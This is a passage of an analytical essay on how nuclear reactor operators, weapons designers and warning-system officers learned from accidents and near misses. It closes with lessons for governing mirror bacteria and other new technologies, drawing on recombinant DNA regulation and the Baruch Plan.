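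The typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the commission's new rules took effect in the same period. INPO has been slow to change bad plants. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years, but the owner made thorough changes only after the commission closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the commission's noticed the corrosion at Davis-Besse before workers found it in 2002.

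Operators reduced frequent failures fastest for two reasons. In 1980, American engineers had roughly 500 failures a year to study, from about seventy reactors with seven shutdowns each, and they could soon see whether a remedy worked. Every shutdown also cost the owner money immediately. Wheatley and colleagues note that American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output in the 1980s and 80% to 90% after 2000, so reliability paid for itself. A higher sea wall, by contrast, costs money now and will probably never earn any back. At the three accident sites, the people who could have acted on a warning had much weaker reasons to do so until the disaster, after which they acted within months or years.

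Success also makes evidence about large accidents scarcer. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on Thomas Wellock's history of American reactor regulation, describes how the industry's lack of serious accidents in its first fifteen years left it with little data for predicting the next failure. The IAEA's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005) warned that significant events were becoming rarer throughout the industry, but that this could hide many unrecorded near misses and less serious events.

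Experience did not make reactors cheaper to build. The French programme had unusually good conditions for learning, because a single state-owned utility ordered 58 similar reactors over about two decades. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that the real cost per kilowatt of capacity still more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. He called this "negative learning", which corresponds to a value of b below zero in the learning curve.

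He had to estimate many of the costs indirectly. In 2012 France's national audit office published the utility's own figures, which showed that costs had at most roughly doubled. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015) used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that costs rose mainly when the utility moved to a larger new model and tended to fall as it built more of the same model.

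The nuclear industry still hopes to gain from building the same design repeatedly. bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months to build, while Rajasthan 7 in India took 163. But Rajasthan 7 was also part of a standard series, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

Rising costs are consistent with the fall in accidents because the two are partly connected. Extra pumps, thicker walls and longer inspections make a reactor more expensive, so a company that learns about a new danger may have fewer accidents but higher costs. This gives builders a reason to ask which requirements they still need.

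### Whether the lessons fade

Governments that want many more reactors have begun to revise the rules that followed earlier accidents. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations completely, with the final versions due in November 2026. Under the order, the commission will have at most eighteen months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. It is also to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

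In January 2026 National Public Radio reported that the US Department of Energy had rewritten its safety orders for a group of experimental reactors, removing hundreds of pages of requirements, and had not published the new versions.

Some of the changes have little to do with the three accidents. A rule about very small doses in normal operation, for example, would not have affected the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. Supporters of the changes also fairly argue that regulators wrote many requirements for large water-cooled plants, and that some smaller designs can cool themselves without pumps or operators. Delay also does harm if people burn coal in the meantime.

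The deadlines worry me more. Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor at Three Mile Island, had a correct warning for over a year and did not pass it on. A reviewer with less time is less likely to find such a memo. Unpublished rules are even worse, because outsiders can't check whether a deleted page was written because of an accident. A regulator could reduce this danger by recording which failure led to each requirement before removing it.

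Japan has relaxed one of its reforms and kept others. After Fukushima it limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. Since June 2025 operators have been able to exclude from the limit any years when a reactor stood idle for regulatory or legal reasons, so some reactors may run more than 60 years after they started. The World Nuclear Association sees no general decline in the performance of reactors over 40 years old, according to bne IntelliNews, but it measured performance by how much electricity they produce.

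In January 2026 Tepco restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the Fukushima accident. The same month another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it had probably selected earthquake data improperly in its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. An informant had alerted the regulator, which suspended its review of the plant.

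## What weapons accidents and false alarms show about learning

Reactor engineers can compare their estimates with the few cores that have melted. Nobody can do this for nuclear weapons, because none has accidentally produced a nuclear explosion and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. People who want to make the weapons safer have had to learn from lesser events. Some are accidents to the weapons, such as crashes and fires, and others are false warnings, in which radars, satellites or computers reported an attack that wasn't happening. The two need separate treatment because an accidental nuclear explosion could destroy a city and still leave people to learn from it, while a false warning could lead to an all-out war.

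### Thirty-two accidents

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* describes thirty-two accidents between 1950 and 1980. Its definition of an accident includes any unexpected event in which a weapon burned, its conventional explosive went off, it released radioactive material or it went missing.

| Period | Accidents | Accidents involving aircraft |
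|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 19 | 19 |
| 1960–69 | 12 | 8 |
| 1970–79 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980 | 1 | 0 |

In at least fourteen of the nineteen accidents in the 1950s, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the nuclear material was not inside a weapon. Crews kept it in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they needed a working bomb. The rest of the bomb still contained a large charge of ordinary explosive. In March 1958, a B-47 bomber accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina, and the explosive wrecked a house and injured six people. According to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), the Air Force then ordered crews to lock bombs in place, which made accidental drops less likely but crashes more hazardous.

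In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material permanently inside each weapon. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and were ready to use sooner, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, if enough other things went wrong, cause a nuclear explosion. The 1960s therefore had fewer accidents than the 1950s but more dangerous ones.

The official list is incomplete and covers only one country. It grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, but still omits four launch accidents with Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962 (Maggelet and Oskins, *How Many Broken Arrows?*, 2014). According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

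### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. Each had a yield of 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The B-52 was on airborne alert, a programme that kept some armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground.

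According to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), cords pulled out the bombs' safety pins as the crashing aircraft broke up, just as they would in a deliberate drop. One bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming sequence until it reached a switch that was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never came on. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

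Parker Jones reviewed the accident in 1969 for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* quotes his conclusion that a single "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Jones also found that short circuits and human error had sometimes left the same kind of switch in the wrong position during flights.

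On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven crew members. The explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. It took them until April to recover the bomb that had fallen into the sea.

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 caught fire near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and crashed on the sea ice. Fire destroyed its four bombs and spread radioactive material. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber near Thule to watch the base's radar station, which scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it.

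In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out the flaw in this precaution. An accidental nuclear explosion on the bomber could have destroyed both the aircraft and the station, and in Washington that would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. A Sandia study had warned in 1959 that commanders might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

### What changed in the weapons

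The Strategic Air Command ended airborne alert in 1968. The Department of Defense cited the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the cost of the flights, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack. The accidents alone might not have been enough to end the flights, since the Goldsboro accident had not stopped them seven years earlier.

Officials also set numerical standards. According to Weaver, an early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, replaced a confusing variety of measures with much stricter ones. They limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal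 conditions, and one in a million in any accident. If the conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion had to be less than one in a million.

Sandia's engineers doubted that they could show whether existing weapons met these standards, and they began testing parts by burning and crushing them. Designers had assumed that a short circuit would disable a weapon, but in the tests circuit boards melted and joined wires that were supposed to stay apart, and blows forced switches closed.

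The engineers responded with a new electrical design, which Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains. Suppose that burning fuel surrounds a bomb:

1. A barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that could set the bomb off.
2. The way through the barrier is a switch called a strong link. It stays locked until it receives a special pattern of signals, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce.
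3. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the bomb needs in order to explode. It fails permanently before the fire can break down the barrier or the strong link.

The bomb stops working before stray electricity can get in. Designers don't have to foresee every possible accident, because they rely on properties such as melting points, which they can measure in a laboratory. Donnell writes that engineers can't "test in" safety, since the tests destroy expensive hardware and no number of them would cover every accident. This design approach is good evidence that people can make a technology safer without waiting for its worst failure. But engineers still needed real accidents to find out what to design against. They learned from Goldsboro that an accidental drop puts a bomb through much the same motions as an intentional one, so a safe bomb needs a separate signal that only a person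 would send.

The laboratories also developed "insensitive" explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium. These explosives are heavier for the same energy, so the US Navy kept the older kind in its Trident missile warheads.

Coded locks protect against theft and disobedience rather than accidents. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with locks called "permissive action links". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, these require two codes to arm a weapon, so that no one can do it alone. A lock helps only if commanders use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays. The Air Force denied this.

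### Better design or fewer flights

Accidents fell from twelve in the 1960s to none in the 1970s mostly because nuclear weapons were flown less often. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and after 1968 bombers no longer circled with nuclear weapons aboard. The new electrical design can't explain the fall, because the first weapons to have it entered service only in 1977. In 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of American weapons had the new design and about a quarter had insensitive explosives.

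Better design affects a different number:

expected nuclear explosions = accidents × chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident

Suppose, with invented figures, that there were twelve accidents a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Ending the flights might cut the accidents to one a decade, a twelvefold improvement. A design that met Walske's standard would then cut the chance of an explosion in each accident to 1 in a million, a thousandfold improvement. The list of accidents would reflect the first improvement but not the second, because the number of nuclear explosions would almost certainly be zero with or without the new design.

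Exposure fell again in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took bombers off ground alert. By then the Air Force had also retired the Titan II, the missile in the last accident on the list. At Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, a repairman dropped a socket, which fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded more than eight hours later, killing one man and throwing the warhead about 600 feet. The warhead's safety devices worked, but the simplest way to prevent another such accident was to stop keeping missiles full of explosive liquid fuel.

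### False warnings of attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. NORAD then built a separate testing site so that engineers would not run simulations on the computers used to detect real attacks.

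On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending a message in the form of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos. Engineers replaced the chip, changed the test message and added checks for corrupted data.

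On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Soviet engineers revised the software and later compared the warnings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

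On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Russia and the United States later agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange warning data, but it never opened.

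The economist Lloyd Dumas reported in Foreign Policy In Focus, soon after the September 2001 attacks, that American warning systems had produced more than 1,150 serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, the only years for which the Pentagon had released figures. That is about one every two and a half days. The total matches the number of conferences that NORAD officers held because a sensor reading might have indicated a threat. They dismissed nearly all of these readings quickly, so "serious" doesn't mean that a war nearly began. Only a handful, including the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, led to a higher-level conference.

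The yearly number of serious alarms rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, then fell to 153 in 1984. The number depends partly on how many sensors were operating and how many missiles and satellites other countries launched, so the rise through 1983 may not reflect a failure to learn.

The precursor method that analysts use for reactors doesn't work well for false alarms, because nobody has reliable failure rates for the steps between a false alarm and a war. Those steps are decisions by a few officers and a head of government, who may have only minutes to make them.

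### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The four alarms had four different causes. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why new faults keep appearing in such systems, which he published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* contrasts a reactor with the tools on an old-fashioned farm. When one tool breaks, the farmer can usually keep using the others while mending it.

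Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. Extra safeguards may not prevent them, because each one adds more parts that can interact. Good management may not prevent them either, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. The people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening when a system is complex, but they need to follow a fixed procedure at once when it is tightly coupled.

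Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley thought this was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, young sailors handle fuel, bombs and jet aircraft on a crowded deck, and many leave after a few years. The researchers found that these "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, had backups for important people and equipment, and trained constantly. They also let junior staff act when they saw danger, so even a low-ranking sailor could stop a landing.

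Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. This case seemed likely to favour the Berkeley researchers' theory, because the forces had money, discipline and many backups, and had never started a war by accident. Finding serious safety problems even there would strongly support Perrow's theory.

He found many, especially in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots hurried to fighters armed with nuclear weapons because they thought a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

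On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Simulated data also caused the 1979 alarm. The lesson of the first alarm had seemed obvious, but it did not prevent a similar mistake elsewhere in the warning system.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Backups had sometimes created new dangers, as at Thule, and people often hid mistakes to avoid blame. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, describes a similar case in his history of weapon safety, published by the National Security Archive (2022). Sandia had designed sensors that would let a missile warhead finish arming only after a real launch. Its staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no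 "goof off" personnel. Sandia's engineers had to overcome this hurt pride as well as technical objections.

La Porte objected that the two theories were not rivals, and that people had stopped every one of these incidents in time. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a prediction that an accident will happen eventually, with no date, is compatible with any number of years without one. Sagan's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that the organisations learned poorly than for the claim that a disaster was bound to happen.

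### What a near miss proves

The organisational researchers James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz noted in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, an airline can conclude that flying is dangerous because the aircraft nearly collided, or that it is safe because they didn't. They suggested that organisations can learn more from a rare event by examining it in detail, asking people with different interests to interpret it, and working out what else could easily have happened.

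Goldsboro shows how this might work. Weaver counts four safety mechanisms on the bomb that came closest to exploding, three of which the crash damaged or activated. Suppose engineers had believed that each mechanism would fail in one crash out of a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of the four would fail is then

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. It is much easier to believe that crashes tend to defeat several mechanisms at once. The success of the fourth mechanism reveals far less. Whether it works in 99 crashes out of 100 or only in two out of three, it would probably have worked this time. A near miss is therefore strong evidence about the safeguards that failed and weak evidence about the one that held.

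Officials often drew the opposite lesson. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they couldn't predict how any weapon in the stockpile would behave in some accidents. Because no weapon had exploded by accident, senior officials decided it was acceptable to study the problem further and make improvements gradually.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks this kind of reasoning leaves out luck. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argued that people are overconfident about their ability to manage nuclear crises because they credit control for outcomes it didn't produce. In October 1962, for example, American leaders who considered invading Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, so they can't have been deliberately managing that danger.

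Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst of nuclear strategy, disagreed in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He reviewed the best-known close calls since 1945 and concluded that most were less close than people say. He attributed the absence of nuclear war more to cautious leaders and effective safeguards than to luck.

Tertrais's argument is strong on the false alarms. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would have received other information. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the displays against sensor data, as their procedures required. The 1995 alarm came when Russia had little reason to expect an American attack. His argument is weaker on the Cuban crisis, when leaders were considering war and lacked important facts.

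The two dangers can also coincide. At the rate of 1977 to 1984, a thirteen-day crisis like that of October 1962 would include about five serious false alarms. Officers who would dismiss a strange reading in a quiet week might be more inclined to believe it during a crisis, and most of the reassuring evidence comes from quiet weeks.

Neither writer can settle the dispute by counting, because there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if all 1,200 weapons in the incidents up to 1968 had been capable of one, the rule of three would exclude only a risk above 1 in 400 per weapon. Walske's standard for accidents is 2,500 times stricter.

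### How secrecy slowed learning

Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable. Stevens himself worried that detailed manuals could show a disloyal soldier how to bypass the safeguards, and he recommended giving fewer people access to them. The armed forces also shared information internally. The Defense Atomic Support Agency told commanders about past accidents and promised quarterly updates in *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a classified letter from the 1960s that later became public.

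But information did not always reach the engineers who needed it. When the Sandia physicist Carl Carlson studied weapon safety in 1959, he had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services. He recommended that the Pentagon report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for weapon design. In December 1964 a nuclear warhead fell 75 feet inside a missile silo in South Dakota, and the Air Force was ready to move it even without expert advice. Sandia's accident report warned that a badly planned recovery could have made the warhead more dangerous, and recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents whether or not anyone asked them to.

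Secrecy also protected officials from pressure to act. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote that the government should modify or retire seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. To support his case, Sandia staff showed officials a display of burned and crushed components. Some officials reacted angrily, and Stevens described the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions".

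The delays lasted longest for the short-range attack missile, which B-52s carried while on alert at their bases. Its problems became widely known only after Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the story. In 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter and almost thirty after the Goldsboro accident, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

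Weapons officials also faced less outside pressure than American reactor owners, whose competitors knew their inspection grades and whose regulator could close a plant. The explosion at Damascus was impossible to hide, and it prompted the Pentagon to compile the main public list of weapons accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

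Stevens wrote his history so that other weapons specialists could learn from it, and he tried to keep its classification low, but Sandia classified it at a higher level. He then prepared a shorter version, which the Department of Energy classified as secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published it, with deletions, in 2022, more than twenty years after he finished it.

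Countries can learn even less from one another. The Soviet government kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public heard about it only in the 1990s. No other nuclear state has published a list of accidents as detailed as the American one, so a hazard that one country has corrected may remain in another's weapons.

### New weapons and less time

All the nuclear states are now renewing or expanding their arsenals. In her talk *Beyond the Precipice*, Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimated the risk of a global nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% a year, or 40% over the 79 years then left in the century. If the years are independent, the total is closer to 33%. The yearly figure is her own judgement, and the accident record can neither confirm nor refute it. She was more specifically concerned about digital equipment. A 2013 Pentagon study had concluded that the United States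 could not count on its military systems, including nuclear ones, to work under a cyberattack.

Lessons from accidents to American weapons can carry over to new designs. A new warhead can use strong and weak links like those in an old one, and a component melts at the same temperature whichever missile carries it. Lessons that depend on procedures are easier to forget. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and the missiles sat unguarded for hours. In 2008 a maintenance crew in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned in a missile silo five days earlier without anyone noticing.

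Newer nuclear states may have to learn some of these lessons for themselves. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate, but each country has nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach the other within minutes.

Warning systems are more likely to return to an early point on the learning curve, because new sensors and software bring new faults. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a false alarm could not have led to an immediate launch. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on its forces, China has been building missile silos, warning satellites and radars that would let it launch before incoming warheads landed. If the reports are right, China will have its first experience of false alarms when its missiles are ready to fire.

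Hypersonic missiles worsen the problem. A hypersonic glider flies lower than an ordinary long-range missile and can turn, so ground radars detect it later and officers can't easily tell where it is going. Speed matters less, because ordinary long-range missiles already travel faster than most hypersonic ones. The officers who dismissed the 1979 alarm needed several minutes to compare the displays with the sensors. If warning times shrink, officers may not have time for that check, even with sensors that make fewer mistakes.

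New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. More deployed warheads would mean more weapons to transport, maintain and guard, which could reverse part of the fall in exposure after 1968. The end of the data exchanges could make an ambiguous warning harder to interpret. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of long-range missile launches and does not depend on New START, but the Norwegian rocket showed that a notification helps only if it reaches the radar operators.

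## What the nuclear record implies for governing newer technologies

Engineers learned to prevent ordinary reactor faults and accidental bomb drops because those failures were common enough to study and small enough to survive. Governments now have to decide how much of that experience applies to three newer technologies: bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, particles released to cool the planet, and advanced AI. Each could fail in some ways that people could survive and study, and in others that they might not survive.

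### Five strategies and the gene-splicing precedent

Morone and Woodhouse identified five strategies that American regulators were using, often incompletely, to avoid catastrophes:

1. Protect against the worst outcome first, by containing the technology, banning its riskiest uses or preparing to limit the damage.
2. Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain.
3. Test the danger deliberately instead of waiting for accidents.
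4. Set priorities, since nobody can test everything.
5. Learn from experience, and arrange in advance to notice mistakes.

Regulators tighten or relax the original protections as tests and experience reduce the uncertainty. People still learn by trial and error, but the protections keep the errors bearable.

Recombinant DNA research came closest to using all five. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. He cancelled the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if a laboratory worker caught the altered bacterium. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did. Scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, drafted safety guidelines in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health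 (NIH) issued formal rules in June 1976.

The rules prohibited six classes of experiment, including any that released altered organisms into the environment or used more than ten litres of culture. For the riskier permitted experiments, researchers had to use air locks and similar equipment to keep the organisms in the laboratory, as well as bacteria too weak to survive outside it.

Scientists then tested whether these bacteria were really that weak. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of them, and all the bacteria died within days. Researchers checked 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain in their stools. The NIH also paid for an attempt to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into the bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. Critics pointed out that even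 this one case was a new route of infection. The NIH relaxed its rules in steps from 1978, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment outright.

Nuclear regulation became stricter over the same period. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the contrast mainly to biologists' ability to contain their worst case and test their estimates. Swallowing the bacteria directly tested the event people feared. Deliberately melting a reactor core would be expensive and dangerous, and would show only one of the many ways such an accident could unfold. Early reactors were small enough that engineers expected the containment building to hold even if the core melted. After about 1966, reactors were too large for engineers to count on this, so regulators had to rely on preventing melts.

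Some critics said biologists hid their disagreements once Congress threatened to regulate them. Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The NIH also funded the research it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet physicists kept arguing publicly about reactors. Self-interest may have led biologists to agree sooner, but they also had experimental results that reactor engineers lacked.

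### What the nuclear institutions can offer

The nuclear industry has its own version of each strategy, with a characteristic weakness.

| Strategy | Nuclear practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial protection | Several layers of defence, ending with a containment building | One cause can defeat several layers |
| Caution | Licensing before operation | Regulators can overlook a hazard that nobody has raised |
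| Deliberate testing | Tests of parts and small reactors | Few tests of how a whole plant fails |
| Priorities | Precursor analysis | Results depend on the risk models |
| Learning from experience | Incident reports and peer inspection | A warning may not lead to a repair |

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor. This works because a reactor can do little harm before its first chain reaction. Regulators of other technologies first have to work out when the danger begins. A mirror bacterium could be dangerous as soon as it was alive, and an AI system may do harm during training or testing, long before a company sells it.

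Licensing also requires a safety standard. After Three Mile Island, American regulators spent years trying to define an acceptable level of risk. Morone and Woodhouse report that the resulting goal did not end the argument, because nobody could show that a particular reactor met it. Anyone who sets a numerical risk threshold for AI or engineered organisms will have the same difficulty.

Governments exchange reports of reactor incidents through a system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly richer countries. The reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acted on them. Peer inspection of American reactors works partly because every owner fears an accident at another owner's plant.

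The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety extends peer review to countries. Each member promises to keep its regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power and to assess the safety of plants before they operate. Usually every three years, members report on their own plants and question one another at a meeting. The treaty contains no penalties. In 2015 a Swiss proposal to add stricter design requirements to it failed, and the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention, but it gave Ukraine no way to recover the Zaporizhzhia power station after Russian troops seized it in March 2022.

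The convention is stronger in practice than its wording suggests, because most members also have national regulators with legal power to close a plant. Peer review adds outside criticism. A governance system for a new technology that copied only the peer review would have no regulator with the legal power to act on that criticism.

### The failed Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger form of international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department that March, noted that a uranium plant could serve either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would struggle to prove a government's intentions. It therefore recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Inspectors would no longer need to judge intentions, because any national plant of that kind would itself be a violation.

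The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. The plan added punishments that no country could veto, and it required the United States to give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

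*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of them about this failure. One concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. It contrasts the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Another stresses how far the discussion went between 1944 and 1951, when the shock of the bomb led senior officials to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

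Both sides in 1946 had reason to fear going first. The Americans would have given up their bombs before they could trust the inspectors, and the Soviets would have opened their country to inspection while the Americans still had bombs. An agreement should be easier to reach before anyone has the technology, particularly if being first to get it offers a country little advantage.

### Mirror bacteria

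Mirror bacteria may be such a case. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such reversed molecules, and nobody has made one.

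In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against doing so. Think Global Health reports that they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explained the danger in several steps:

1. A mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals. Engineers might also enable it to use ordinary sugar.
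2. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.
3. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut. Immune systems recognise most of them by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium.
4. It could then multiply in people, animals and plants, and evolve as it spread.

Adamala and colleagues, most of whom were sceptical at first, could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

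Weakening the bacteria, which worked for recombinant DNA, would help much less here. Engineers can make a bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but a mutation may remove this need. A litre of culture can hold about a trillion cells. If one cell in 100 million has the mutation, the litre contains about 10,000 cells that could live outside. With two such nutrients and independent mutations, the expected number is

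10^12 × 10^-8 × 10^-8 = 0.0001

or one such cell in every 10,000 litres. More nutrients would reduce the number further. But none of them would stop a person from engineering the dependence out again, which Adamala and colleagues expect to be fairly easy once a working mirror bacterium exists. They also doubt that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect whole ecosystems.

Their warning relies on inference about an organism nobody has observed, which is an important weakness. According to the news site KZ24, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Scientists can investigate some of this safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, and experiments so far suggest that these proteins provoke antibodies poorly. Such tests can't settle how a living mirror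 bacterium would behave, because its parts may interact in ways that separate tests miss, as Häfele argued about reactors. In the trial that reassured people about recombinant DNA, volunteers swallowed the organism, but doing the same with a mirror bacterium would be the event that people fear.

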